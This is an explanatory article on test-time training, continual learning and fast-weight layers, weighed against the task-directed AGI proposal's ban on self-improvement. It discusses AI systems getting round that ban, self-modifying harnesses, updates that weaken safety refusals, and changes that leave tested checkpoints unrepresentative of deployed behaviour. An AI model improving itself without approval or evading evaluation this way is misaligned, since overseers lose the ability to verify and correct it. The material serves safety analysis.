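# Test-time training and continual weight updates in task-limited AI systems

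## The ban on self-improvement, and what a weight update is

A neural network is a program whose outputs depend on a large set of numbers called weights or parameters. Developers set the weights by training the network on data. In most AI models, the weights then stay fixed, and every user gets the same ones. A system that uses test-time training also changes its weights on data available when someone uses it, before or while it answers. In continual learning, the system learns from a stream of new experience and keeps the changes, ideally without losing what it learned before.

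Both methods seem to conflict with an older proposal for building powerful AI safely, in which the AI carries out bounded tasks for its operators, stops when each one is done, and may not improve itself. An AI that changes its own weights to get better answers appears to be improving itself. Whether that breaks the rule depends on why the rule exists and on what a weight update does inside a network.

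### Bounded tasks and open-ended goals

The proposal developed in the mid-2010s, mainly in the writings of Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and in Arbital, an online reference work to which he contributed heavily. It concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can learn new domains much as people can. Arbital's *Task-directed AGI* defines a task-directed AGI as one that follows a series of human orders, each limited enough to be completed with bounded effort and resources. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls such a system a genie and contrasts it with a "sovereign", which pursues long-term goals in the world on its own judgement.

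A sovereign would presumably improve itself as far as it could. A genie needs only enough power for its tasks, and it can ask its user questions before and during the work. Its designers also have less to specify. Defining "cure cancer" so that it rules out killing patients or causing other harm is hard, but perhaps easier than defining all of human value. Arbital describes the gain as at most a step from "impossibly difficult" to "insanely difficult", and warns that the operators hold a very powerful tool and may misuse it for as long as it runs.

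*Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI* (Yudkowsky, 2016) gives the example of an AI ordered to paint every car on Earth pink. The AI should do only that. It should not paint everything in sight in case some of it counts as a car, or build a second AI that paints the cars and then fills the universe with pink cars.

It is hard to specify when an AI should stop. Arbital's *Task (AI goal)* gives the example of a magic broomstick ordered to fill a cauldron by one o'clock. It gets the maximum score of 1 if the cauldron is at least 90% full. If the broomstick picks whatever action has the highest expected score, it floods the workshop, because its cameras might be faulty, so the probability that the cauldron is full never reaches exactly 1 and another bucket always raises it a little. The fix is to have the broomstick accept any plan with an expected score of at least 0.95, carry it out,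 and do nothing further. This bounds only the top-level goal. If a component inside the AI tries to improve, say, memory efficiency "as far as possible", the system as a whole is still open-ended. A learning process is one such component, so bounding the task does not by itself bound the learning.

### Reasons for the ban

The definition of a task-directed AGI does not rule out self-improvement. The ban is a separate rule, stated most fully in Arbital's *Known-algorithm non-self-improving agent*. The article describes a scenario in which the first AI powerful enough to change the course of events consists of "known, human-understood algorithms" and "is not engaging in extensive self-modification". Its power would come from another source, such as a very large computing cluster, and its builders would constantly monitor its processes and the problems it was solving.

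They could do so only if they understood what they were watching, and this is the main reason for the rule. *Ontology identification*, a companion essay on how an AI's goals connect to its model of the world, illustrates the problem. Suppose programmers want an AI to make diamonds. They find where its world-model represents carbon atoms and write a goal that counts carbon atoms bound to four others. If the AI later comes to model matter as nuclei and electrons, the goal no longer refers to anything in its model. According to *Ontology identification*, the trouble would probably start well before the AI learned any new physics, as soon as it found a more efficient way to represent diamonds. Programmers would avoid most of this problem if the AI's representations didn't change.

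The argument is somewhat weaker for present-day neural networks. Engineers know the training algorithm completely but can interpret only part of what the trained weights compute, so a ban on updates would preserve only a limited understanding of the system. It would still keep the deployed system the same as the one that was tested.

The ban also limits the system's capability. Arbital's *Advanced agent properties* lists self-improvement among the ways an AI might gain new abilities, including abilities beyond those its developers trained and verified. If limited tasks need only limited powers, it is safest never to build more. Yudkowsky, in *Limited AGI*, admits that this is difficult. A general system doesn't have separate modules for thinking about cars and planes, so designers can't hold its ability with cars at one level while raising its ability with planes. Greater ability also helps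 with almost any goal, so a planning system would find reasons to seek it in many situations.

Yudkowsky's rule for the car-painting AI is accordingly weaker than a total ban. The AI should not want to improve itself beyond what the job requires, and should ask the user before it develops any new technology that the job does require. A political version came in March 2024 from the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings of scientists. The *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (IDAIS, 2024) would bar any AI from copying or improving itself "without explicit human approval and assistance", and this includes creating new systems of similar or greater ability. Both versions rely on human approval, but neither specifies how large a change must be to need it.

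Arbital's *Consequentialist preferences are reflectively stable by default* argues that an AI which understands the effects of changing itself will protect its goals. Gandhi, for example, would refuse a pill that made him want to kill, because he would then kill people, and he does not want that now. A less advanced AI may not know which changes are safe. In *Reflective stability*, Yudkowsky calls an agent reflectively stable in some respect if, when choosing how to rewrite itself or build a successor, it would only build one that thinks similarly in that respect. A broomstick that settles for 0.95 fails this test, since a successor that maximises without limit would also clear 0.95. The broomstick could therefore accept a self-modification that removes the feature that saved the workshop.

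Capable AIs might decline to improve themselves for much the same reason. In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, Salib (2026) distinguishes the ability to self-improve from the abilities to recognize the risk of a misaligned AI and to align the improved version, and argues that these abilities are much more likely to arrive in the safer orders. If so, the ban matters most for a system that can improve itself but cannot yet see the danger. Most weight updates, however, involve no such deliberation, because a fixed procedure changes the weights without giving the network a chance to refuse.

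Critics of the proposal include a commenter on the Arbital entry who sees no meaningful line between "self-modification" and the ordinary use of AI tools to design better AI. The commenter argues that if people can control this year's systems, using them to help build next year's adds no special difficulty. The reply is that AI systems may help more with improving AI than with controlling it. Eurisko, a program by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat, managed some self-improvement but left every question of control to Lenat. Neither side has much to go on beyond intuition and this one old program. The Arbital entry concedes that a non-self-improving AI might lose the race to one that improves itself, and that intending to build an AI that doesn't improve itself is not enough to ensure that it won't. People cannot rewire their brains, but they invented calculators to do arithmetic in a way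 their brains do not, and an AI under the ban might find similar ways around it.

The wording also leaves unclear how much self-modification is banned and whether ordinary learning counts. The known-algorithm agent avoids "extensive" self-modification, but Arbital's *Strategic AGI typology* allows none at all, and the entry on task-directed AGI permits a "very weakly" self-modifying system. One commenter says that a network in training is "improving itself" under some definitions, but that this does not change the algorithm so much that people no longer understand it. Another asks where an agent would fall if it kept finding better features of its data, trained itself on them, and perhaps reached general intelligence that way, but nobody on the page replies. The resulting rival readings of the ban differ over which weight updates they permit, so comparing them requires knowing what an update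 is.

### One step of learning

Training needs a measure of how wrong the network is. This is the loss, a single number that is high when the outputs are bad and low when they are good. For a language model it usually reflects how little probability the model gave to the word that in fact came next. Write θ for all the weights together and L(θ) for the loss. The basic update is the gradient step:

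θ' = θ − η∇L(θ)

Here the gradient ∇L(θ) is a list with one entry per weight. Each entry gives the rate at which the loss rises as that weight increases. Because of the minus sign, each weight moves in the direction that lowers the loss. The learning rate η, a small number the engineers choose, sets the size of the move.

For example, a network with one weight, w, might predict wx for an input x. If w = 1, x = 2 and the right answer is 3, the prediction is 2 and the squared error is (2 − 3)² = 1. The gradient of the squared error is 2x(wx − 3) = 2 × 2 × (−1) = −4. With a learning rate of η = 0.1, the new weight is 1 − 0.1 × (−4) = 1.4. The prediction becomes 2.8 and the error falls to 0.04. Another step on the same example would give w = 1.48 and an error of 0.0016. A learning rate of 0.3 would have overshot on the first step, raising w to 2.2, the prediction to 4.4 and the error to 1.96.

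This network also shows why updates worry people who test AI. Suppose that before the step a tester had tried x = 5, got the answer 5, and found it correct. After the step the same input gives 7, so the test result no longer holds. Nobody trained the network on x = 5, but it uses the same weight for every input. A large model has billions of weights and can respond far more flexibly, so a step need not disturb all its outputs this crudely. But its inputs share weights too, and only experiments can show how much safety training an update undoes and how many test results it invalidates.

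Only w changed during all of this. A person wrote the formula and picked η, and both stayed the same. In one sense, then, we know the algorithm as well as before, although the network now behaves differently.

### Adapters, freezing and memory

Engineers often leave the main weights alone and train a small added set, called an adapter. In the most common kind, low-rank adaptation or LoRA, the addition to a large table of weights is the product of two thin tables. A table of 4,096 by 4,096 holds about 16.8 million weights. Two thin tables of 4,096 by 8 and 8 by 4,096 hold 65,536 in total, or 1/256 as many, and the gradient step changes only those. Updates therefore take less computation and memory, and they are easy to undo, since deleting the adapter restores the original model exactly. But even a small adapter can make the system behave quite differently from the original while it is in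 place.

*When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2026) describes the usual order of work as train, freeze, evaluate, deploy. Developers may later collect feedback and train a new version, but they evaluate it again before release. Because the model is frozen, a government institute's test report still applies to the product people use. As of January 2026, the Initiative judged that continual learning at scale had not reached the leading models and was still some way off. A weight update changes the network itself. Many products seem to learn from their users because they recall a name or a past conversation, but text in the prompt or in a memory file changes only the network's input.

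To explore what happens when weights are not frozen, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative imagines a coding assistant called CodeBot, whose weights change whenever users accept, reject or correct its suggestions. Saying that "CodeBot learns" is too vague to show whether the ban applies. Four questions make the description more precise, and they apply to any system that updates its weights.

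Weight updates differ in who fixed the update rule, what the rule is designed to improve, how long the change lasts, and who else receives it. The developers fixed CodeBot's rule, as they did for the one-weight network. A system that writes its own rule, or decides for itself when to apply it, is much closer to what the ban's proponents feared. CodeBot's update signal is the user's reaction, so it will drift towards code that people accept, which may or may not work. An update that the system discards after one answer leaves the tested weights in place for the next, while CodeBot's updates accumulate for as long as it runs. Giving each customer a separate adapter keeps one team's bad habits within that team, but if all customers share one set of weights, a correction typed in one office changes the code that the assistant writes in every other.

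## Training on one task, answering, and resetting

Unlike CodeBot's updates, a reset update lasts for only one task. The system trains briefly on the task, answers with the changed weights, and then returns to the tested checkpoint, the saved weights that the developers evaluated before release. Of all weight updates, this kind seems the most likely to suit an AI that is not allowed to improve itself.

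Antonelli, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Test-Time Training Undermines Safety Guardrails*, write the update as

θ' = T(θ, D; λ)

Here θ is the original weights, D the data the system adapts to, and λ a set of choices that engineers make in advance, such as the learning rate and the number of steps. T is the training procedure. The model answers with θ', and then the system goes back to θ. In practice this takes five steps:

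1. Collect adaptation data. This can be the input itself, solved examples that came with it, similar items from a database, or the model's own attempts at the problem.
2. Choose a loss or a reward that the system can compute from this data without having the answer.
3. Take a few gradient steps, often on an adapter.
4. Answer with the changed weights.
5. Delete the adapter, or reload the original weights if the training changed them directly.

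Choosing the loss is the hard part, because in ordinary training somebody supplies the right outputs, and here the right output is what the user wants to find out. Some methods learn instead from the input or from examples that resemble it. Others use reinforcement learning, in which the model tries the problem many times and the update makes the better-scoring attempts more likely.

### Learning from the input or from examples

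Fitting a separate model for each new case goes back at least to the 1970s. *Learning to Discover at Test Time* (Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues, 2026) describes locally weighted regression, which finds the new case's nearest neighbours in the training data, fits a simple model to them, and uses that model to make a prediction. A straight line refitted at every point can follow a very crooked curve. A model refitted for each case only has to be good at that case, rather than at every input it might meet. *Learning to (Learn at Test Time)* (2024) states the general principle that each test input defines its own learning problem.

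In 2020 Yu Sun and colleagues applied this to image classifiers given pictures unlike the ones they were trained on. A new picture has no label, so the system has to create an exercise whose answer it already has. One common exercise is to hide part of the picture and train the network to fill it in. This task uses many of the same layers as classification, so training on it can improve classification too. Moritz Hardt and Yu Sun brought the older lookup method to language models in 2023. For each prompt, their system found similar passages in the training data and trained on them before making a prediction.

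In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training for Few-Shot Learning*, Akyürek, Damani and colleagues (2024) tried the approach on a kind of problem the model had not seen, using the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of visual puzzles devised by François Chollet. Each puzzle contains two to seven pairs of coloured grids, and each pair shows a grid before and after an unstated rule is applied. The solver must apply the same rule to a new grid and has two attempts to get every cell right.

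A handful of examples is very little to train on, so Akyürek and colleagues turned each puzzle into many. If a puzzle has examples A, B and C, the system can, for example, practise predicting C's output from A and B, or B's output from A and C. It can also shuffle the order of the examples, rotate or flip all the grids, or swap the colours, because these changes preserve the underlying pattern. This yields up to 250 practice puzzles. The system trains a new adapter on them, then solves several rotated and flipped versions of the test grid, turns the results back, and chooses its answer by vote. It starts the next puzzle with another new adapter.

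A model with one billion weights improved about sixfold on 80 puzzles, from 5% to 29%. The 29% may really be a count, because the paper's figures for how many fewer puzzles each altered version solved imply that the full method solved 29 of the 80, or 36%. The system solved 55% fewer puzzles when its practice puzzles left out rotations and other transformations, and 38% fewer when it trained on each pair of grids separately, with no other examples in view. It solved 24% fewer with a single adapter for all the puzzles, apparently because the puzzles look alike but required conflicting changes to the weights.

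On the full public evaluation set, the score of a model with eight billion weights rose from 18.3% to 47.1%. Some of that gain came from the voting, which needs no training. When Akyürek and colleagues applied their procedure to another team's model and combined it with that team's program-writing system, they reached about 62%, slightly above the human average of 60.2%. The combined system scored only 47.5% on a hidden set of puzzles. This lower figure is probably a better guide to performance on new puzzles, because the researchers tuned their settings on the 80 public puzzles and the base model's original training data may have included public puzzles.

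They also tested 27 language tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, with ten solved examples for each. Putting the examples in the prompt gave 50.5% accuracy, and training on them as well gave 57.8%. The gains were largest on tasks with a regular structure, such as matching brackets. But accuracy at evaluating Boolean expressions, which takes step-by-step computation, fell from 85.7% to 80.4%. On these language tasks, a shared adapter did better than separate ones, because practice at one logic task helped with another. A system that resets after each task loses that benefit, which is one reason developers are interested in updates that last.

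The ARC puzzles that Akyürek and colleagues used are now called ARC-AGI-1, and harder versions have followed. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best competition score on the private test of ARC-AGI-2 rose from 24.03% in 2025 to 91.25% in December 2026. ARC-AGI-3 replaces the puzzles with small games that have no stated rules or goal. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads on its standard set-up with 81.2%, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra has scored 100% on a set-up that lets it keep its reasoning from one move to the next.

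High scores no longer require training on the test items. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry that scored 75.56% on the public ARC-AGI-3 leaderboard without training any weights on the games. The entry learns each game by testing hypotheses and writing the results to files. Test-time training is still attractive when money is short. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde trained a small network from scratch on the puzzles, with the test answers hidden, in an hour and a half on one consumer graphics card. The network scored only 7% on ARC-AGI-2.

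### Rewarding the most popular answer

Often a task comes with questions but no solved examples. *TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) addresses this case with test-time reinforcement learning, in which the model answers the same question many times. The method treats the most common answer as correct, gives a reward of 1 to every attempt that reached it and 0 to the rest, and updates the weights to raise the expected reward.

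Suppose the right answer to a question is 42, and eight attempts give 42 four times, 36 three times and 40 once. The four attempts that reached 42 get a reward of 1, and the others get 0. GRPO, the training algorithm that Zuo and colleagues mainly used, subtracts the average reward (0.5) from each reward and divides the result by the standard deviation (also 0.5). The attempts that reached 42 therefore score +1 and the others score −1. The update then makes the reasoning that led to 42 more likely and the reasoning that led to the other answers less likely.

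Now suppose instead that 36 comes up four times and 42 three times. The rewards are computed the same way, so 36 gets +1 and 42, the right answer, gets −1. In a toy model, the only weights are one score per answer, and the probability of an answer is proportional to e raised to its score. If the popular answer has probability p and some other answer has probability q, a gradient step on the expected reward raises the popular answer's score by ηp(1 − p) and lowers the other's by ηpq, where η is the learning rate. With η = 1, and starting from the shares in the sample, the probability of 36 rises from 50% to 60% after one step and 69% after two, while the probability of 42 falls from 37.5% to 29% and then 22%. The model becomes steadily more confident and less accurate, and the loop contains no information that could correct it.

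Several later papers try to break this cycle. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the same growth in a false answer's share of the vote, and adds an outside tool that checks answers before they count. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) accepts the majority answer as correct only if the majority is large, and otherwise uses the votes to rule answers out. The problem is likely to be worst on hard questions. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that the majority on such questions may reflect a systematic error.

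The method works surprisingly well. When Zuo and colleagues applied it to Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open model for mathematics, accuracy rose from 12.9% to 40.2% on AIME 2024, a difficult school competition, and from 46.7% to 83.4% on MATH-500, a broader set of 500 problems. On MATH-500, the learning curve came close to that of a model trained on the true answers. On another test, a smaller model's final accuracy was more than 20 points above that of its own initial majority vote, so it had done more than learn to copy that vote.

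Zuo and colleagues offer an explanation they call the "lucky hit". At the start of training on AIME 2024, the vote picked the right answer for only 37% of the questions, yet 92% of the individual rewards were correct. Suppose the right answer is still 42, and eight attempts give 36 twice and 40, 48, 54, 60, 12 and 7 once each. The vote wrongly picks 36, but the six attempts that gave other answers are also wrong and get a reward of 0, so six of the eight rewards are correct.

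This explains why the rewards are mostly accurate, but I think it explains less of the learning than it seems to, because in this example the update makes only the two wrong attempts more likely. Most of the improvement has to come from questions where the vote is right, or from habits that help on every question.

There are signs of such habits. Before training, a smaller version of the model solved 25.9% of the easiest MATH-500 problems but 36.3% of those of medium difficulty. It wrote more than 2,300 tokens (word fragments) per easy problem, close to the limit of 3,072. After training, it wrote about 620 and solved 71.2% of the easy problems. It probably learned, in part, to finish an answer and stop.

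The gains shrink as the problems get harder, from 45 points on the easiest of five difficulty levels to 17 on the hardest. A model with very little relevant knowledge may not improve at all. Mistral-Nemo, an open model, started at 0.8% on AIME 2024 and ended at 0%.

Zuo and colleagues do not reset the weights between questions, so what the system learns from one question carries over to the next. For AIME 2024, the system goes through the whole set of questions 80 times. This is a reset update only if the operator treats the entire exam as one task and discards the weights at the end. How much a system may learn before each reset therefore depends on how large a task its operators allow.

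### Training on one problem to beat a record

For some problems, a program can score any proposed solution, so no vote is needed. Yuksekgonul and colleagues built TTT-Discover for such problems. It trains a model on a single problem to try to find one solution better than any known. One of their problems was to write a faster GPU kernel, a routine that runs on a graphics chip. The score depends on how fast the kernel runs, and is zero if its results are wrong.

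The system makes 512 attempts per round for 50 rounds, or 25,600 in all. It saves the attempts and starts new ones from earlier solutions. It favours solutions that scored well or led to good ones, and gives a bonus to those it has rarely started from. After each round, it takes one gradient step on an adapter. A run costs about $500 with gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI.

Ordinary reinforcement learning raises the average reward, but setting a record takes only one excellent attempt. TTT-Discover therefore weights each attempt by e^(βR), where R is its reward and β sets how strongly the best attempts dominate, and divides by the group's average of that quantity. Suppose four attempts score 0, 0, 1 and 2, and β is 2. Their weights are about 0.06, 0.06, 0.46 and 3.41. The method then subtracts 1 from each weight, and only the best attempt stays positive. The update therefore makes the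 attempt that scored 1 less likely, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning would have made it more likely because it beat the average of 0.75.

The resulting kernel for one operation used in predicting protein structures took 1,161 microseconds on Nvidia's H100 chip, compared with 1,371 for the best human entry in a past competition. TTT-Discover also improved the best known upper bound in a problem that Paul Erdős posed in 1955, from 0.380924 to 0.380876, and would narrowly have won two past programming contests. However, it did not beat the best human entry in a second kernel competition, and it fell short of an earlier AI result on one of the mathematical inequalities. On the Erdős problem, the frozen model also beat the earlier record without training, reaching 0.380906 in 25,600 independent attempts.

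Yuksekgonul and colleagues ran the kernel task with parts of the method switched off, which helps to separate the effect of the weight updates from that of the saved attempts. These are the running times of the best kernel from each run:

| | Every attempt starts from scratch | Attempts build on saved ones |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen weights | 5,352 µs | 2,061 µs |
| Updated weights | 5,274 µs | 1,203 µs |

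On their own, the weight updates achieved almost nothing. Reusing saved attempts cut the time by more than half with the weights frozen, and adding updates then cut it by a further 42%. This further cut depended on favouring the best attempts, since updates that aimed at the average reward reached only 1,986. A later method, *Evolving in Thought Space* (2026), saves money by training only a small model that suggests what to change, not the larger model that writes the solutions.

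*SIA* (Hebbar, Manawat and colleagues, 2026) combines weight updates with changes to the harness, the program that supplies a model's prompts and tools and reads its answers. A second model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, studies the log of each run and rewrites the harness. Once rewriting stops helping, it switches to training an adapter for the first model and also chooses the training algorithm. The base model and adapter size are the same as in TTT-Discover.

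On a test of choosing the right criminal charge from 191 in Chinese law, accuracy rose from 13.5% to 50.0% with a better harness and to 70.1% with weight updates. The kernel from the same competition ran in 12,483 microseconds with the harness alone and 1,017 with updates. On a third task, cleaning up noisy data on gene activity in single cells, the score rose from 0.241 to 0.289.

The 70.1% accuracy on the legal task may not carry over to new cases, because the training rewards came from running the model's programs on the same test cases used to measure accuracy. Much of the twelvefold gain on the kernel is due to a poor starting point. In the TTT-Discover experiments, the same base model had already reached 2,061 microseconds with its weights frozen and saved attempts to build on. A conference version, *SIA-W*, reports smaller gains from adding weight updates, which are easier to believe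 and still substantial: 16 percentage points on the legal task, a 19% shorter running time and a 19% better score on the cell data.

A high score can also be misleading. Hebbar and colleagues warn that the harness and the weights both adapt to the same fixed scoring program, so together they may score well on it but fail elsewhere. The organisers of the kernel competition reviewed TTT-Discover's winning entry and noted that it stores some numbers at lower precision. The rules allowed this, but it could cause errors in full-scale use.

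### How far a temporary update can go

Resetting limits how long a gain lasts but not how large it gets. Evaluators who tested only the saved checkpoint of Akyürek and colleagues' larger model would have recorded 18% on ARC, while the system in use solved 47%. This gap hardly matters for harmless puzzles, but for a dangerous ability, a test of the frozen model could put the system below a safety threshold that it would cross during a task.

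The update signal limits the gain. If all eight attempts at a question get the same reward, each reward equals the average and GRPO provides no learning signal. TTT-Discover needs problems with graded scores for a similar reason, since partial successes can guide the updates. But a system can create a signal when the problem itself provides none. AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that reached the silver-medal standard at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, generated easier variants of each hard problem and trained on those first.

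Training on one task can also affect a model's behavior beyond that task. Zuo and colleagues found that a model trained on one set of questions also improved on the others. Some effects are less welcome. Antonelli and colleagues found that even brief training on a user's own prompt can weaken a model's refusals. The reset removes these changes, but they affect the model's behavior until then.

TTT-Discover also resembles Arbital's broomstick, which never stopped adding water. Yuksekgonul and colleagues define a discovery as any solution that beats the best one known, but their algorithm keeps looking for a higher score after finding one, until its 50 rounds are up. The 50-round limit bounds the effort, as the definition of a task-directed AGI requires. The learning process has no score that counts as good enough to stop, but engineers could easily add one.

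### What outlasts the reset

The answer remains after the weights are reset. Once TTT-Discover returns its best solution, the weights that found it are no longer needed. In such cases, the output contains much of what the system learned. When Hebbar and colleagues trained their model on the cell data, the first new checkpoint added two lines of code that round the estimated counts to whole numbers and remove negative ones, a step that no version of the harness had included. With those two lines in place, the program works just as well without the adapter.

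Saved attempts and tools can also remain after a reset. TTT-Discover's store of earlier solutions would give a second run on the same problem a head start, even from the original weights. The SIA harness gained a program that passes compiler errors back to the model and another that times the model's kernels, and both remain after the adapter is deleted.

Results on ARC-AGI-3 suggest how much saved records can improve performance. In ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the model scored 62.7% when it could carry forward only the notes it chose to keep, and 99.9% when the harness also preserved its earlier reasoning. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) had frozen models write each game's rules as a program, test it against what happened, and plan with it. All of these records belong to a single game, and an operator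 could erase them afterwards. But if the operator restores the weights and keeps the files, the system may behave quite differently from the one evaluators tested, even though the weights are identical.

A stricter reset would clear the files, tools and saved attempts along with the weights. It could not clear the output, and some outputs improve AI. Faster GPU kernels make neural networks cheaper to train and run, potentially including the next version of the model that wrote the kernels. Developers can also add a system's best answers to its successor's training data. In both cases, developers can use the output to build a later model after the temporary weights are gone.

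## Network layers that learn while they read

The methods that train on a single task add a training stage to an ordinary network. Some newer designs build the training into the network, so that certain weights, called fast weights, change with every stretch of text the model reads. The rest, called slow weights, stay as the developers left them.

Fast weights date from the 1980s, and they have returned because long inputs take a lot of computation. Most language models are transformers, which rely on attention layers. For each token, an attention layer computes three vectors (lists of numbers): a key, a value and a query. It compares the current query with the key of every earlier token and mixes the corresponding values, giving more weight to closer matches. This allows nearly perfect recall, but the list of keys and values keeps growing, so each new token takes more computation than the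 last. Recurrent networks, an older family, instead compress everything read so far into a state of fixed size. Each token then takes the same amount of computation, but some information is lost.

### The inner and outer loops

*Learning to (Learn at Test Time)* proposed a recurrent layer whose state is itself a small model. The layer trains this model on the text as it arrives:

W_t = W_{t−1} − η∇ℓ(W_{t−1}; x_t)

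Here x_t is the vector for token t, W_t is the fast weights after that token, ℓ is a loss and η is the learning rate. This is the same gradient step as in the one-weight network, repeated for each token, and is called the inner loop. The small model f learns to predict each token's value v from its key k, so the loss is ‖f(k; W) − v‖², the sum of the squared errors. After the update, the layer feeds the token's query to the same small model and passes the result to the rest of the network.

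Predicting values from keys is useful only because of the outer loop, which runs before release. Developers run the whole network on a large collection of texts with the inner updates switched on, measure how well it predicts the next token, and adjust the slow weights to improve the predictions. The slow weights determine how a token becomes a key, a value and a query, and therefore what the inner loss rewards. The outer loop also learns the starting point W₀ and can learn the size of the steps. Because the final predictions depend on the inner gradient steps, the outer loop must take gradients of gradients. After release, only the inner loop runs.

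The 2024 experiments used two versions with up to 1.3 billion parameters. In TTT-Linear the small model is a single table of weights, and in TTT-MLP it is a two-layer network. (An MLP, or multilayer perceptron, is the plain network that follows attention in each transformer block.) On 32,000-token book excerpts, the predictions of Mamba, a leading recurrent design at the time, stopped improving after about 16,000 tokens, while those of both TTT versions kept improving, as a transformer's do. TTT-MLP made better use of long texts than TTT-Linear, but it was slow because its larger state had to be moved in and out of memory.

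### Updating the main network

Tandon, Dalal and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context*, dropped the exercise with keys and values. Their model, TTT-E2E, predicts each next token as it reads and trains on its errors with the same loss as in ordinary training. Its attention reaches back only 8,000 tokens, so it can retain older information only in its weights. After every 1,000 tokens, it takes one gradient step on the MLPs in the last quarter of its blocks. Each of those blocks also has a second MLP that stays fixed, to protect what the model learned before release.

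The outer loop was essential. In a toy model without attention, inner updates barely helped when the starting weights came from ordinary training. When the outer loop had prepared the starting weights for these updates, the model predicted text almost as well as one with full attention.

At three billion parameters, TTT-E2E predicted text slightly better than a transformer with full attention, and it kept this lead at every length up to 128,000 tokens. At that length it also read its input 2.7 times as fast. The lead is already there in the first 1,000 tokens, before any update, so not all of it comes from learning during use. Tandon and colleagues suggest that the starting weights only have to suit the opening of a text, since later updates supply weights for the rest.

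TTT-E2E does poorly at exact recall. When the task was to find a passkey hidden in 128,000 tokens, full attention succeeded 99% of the time and TTT-E2E 6%. A model with the same 8,000-token window but no updates succeeded 7% of the time. Both low rates are close to the share of the text that the window covers, about 6%. The updates evidently preserved the gist of the text, which helps with prediction, but not the passkey. TTT-E2E also trains 3.4 times slower than full attention at 8,000 tokens, the length at which most of the training takes place.

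TTT-E2E also trains on the text it generates. Once it has generated 1,000 tokens, it takes a gradient step on them before continuing. There is little evidence that this is harmless. Its continuations of 8,000 tokens scored no worse than a transformer's when another model graded them, and the researchers read about 20 samples. An agent that works for hours may write far more than 8,000 tokens.

TTT-Linear and TTT-E2E were trained from scratch for inner updates, which is costly for a large model. Feng, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *In-Place Test-Time Training*, start from an existing model and use the last table of weights in its MLPs as the fast weights. The model processes a chunk of text, typically 512 or 1,024 tokens, with the current table and then updates it:

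W ← W + η(v₁z₁ᵀ + v₂z₂ᵀ + …)

For each token in the chunk, z is the vector that enters the table and v is a target built partly from the tokens that come next. The product vzᵀ is a table whose entry in row i and column j is the i-th number in v times the j-th number in z. A chunk's update affects only later chunks, so the model cannot use upcoming tokens to predict those same tokens. At the end of each document, the table returns to its original values.

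Feng and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, an open model with four billion weights, on about 35 billion more tokens, with and without the updates. They tested both versions on RULER, a set of tasks that require finding and combining facts in long inputs. The updates raised accuracy from 74.3% to 78.7% at 64,000 tokens and from 74.8% to 77.0% at 128,000, but made almost no difference at 4,000.

The gain may depend on that long preparation. In *Test-Time Training with Next-Token Prediction*, Ouyang, Cai and Hu (2026) tried the in-place method on four models with at most two billion tokens of further training. All four scored lower on RULER than their released versions. Further training without the updates lowered the three larger models' scores about as much, so the updates were probably not the main cause, but they didn't recover the loss either. Ouyang, Cai and Hu got better results when they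 changed the target to the network's own internal state at the next token and calculated one best-fitting change after the model had read the prompt. This raised the four released models' scores by 2.9 to 4.1 points.

### One computation, two descriptions

All of these systems seem to change their own weights during use, but the simplest of them can be described just as correctly without any reference to learning.

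Take a TTT layer whose small model is one table, so that its prediction for a key k is Wk. The gradient of the loss ‖Wk − v‖² is 2(Wk − v)kᵀ. If W starts at zero, the gradient there is −2vkᵀ, and a step with η = 1/2 adds exactly vkᵀ to the table. Suppose also that the layer computes every gradient at the starting weights, not at the latest ones. After t tokens the table is then

W_t = v₁k₁ᵀ + v₂k₂ᵀ + … + v_tk_tᵀ

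and its output for a query q is

W_tq = v₁(k₁·q) + v₂(k₂·q) + … + v_t(k_t·q)

where k·q means multiplying the matching entries of k and q and adding up the results. The last line is the definition of linear attention, an ordinary layer that adds up the earlier values, each multiplied by how well its key matches the query. It differs from standard attention mainly in leaving out a step that turns the matches into percentages.

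Two tokens are enough to check that linear attention gives the same output as taking a gradient step on each token. Let the first token have key (1, 0) and value (5, 0), and the second have key (0.6, 0.8) and value (0, 5). The first gradient step gives a table with rows (5, 0) and (0, 0). The second adds rows (0, 0) and (3, 4), for a total of (5, 0) and (3, 4). For the query (0.6, 0.8), the output is (5 × 0.6 + 0 × 0.8, 3 × 0.6 + 4 × 0.8), or (3, 5). Linear attention weights each value by how strongly its key matches the query, which is 0.6 for the first token and 1 for the second. Its output is 0.6 × (5, 0) + 1 × (0, 5), which is also (3, 5).

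Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber had already shown in *Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers* (2021) that linear attention is formally equivalent to a fast-weight design from the early 1990s. The in-place update has the same additive form, so it could also be written as a frozen weight matrix with a parallel linear attention layer.

The match is exact only if the layer takes all its gradients at the start. If it takes the second gradient at the updated weights, it first computes the table's current output for the second key, (3, 0). The right value is (0, 5), so the error is (−3, 5), and the layer adds only this correction. The table's rows become (3.2, −2.4) and (3, 4). The query (0.6, 0.8) now returns exactly (0, 5), but the first key returns (3.2, 3) instead of (5, 0). In the 2024 experiments, taking fresh gradients in this way every 16 tokens helped more than any other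 change, cutting perplexity, a measure of how uncertain the model is about the next token, from 14.05 to 12.35.

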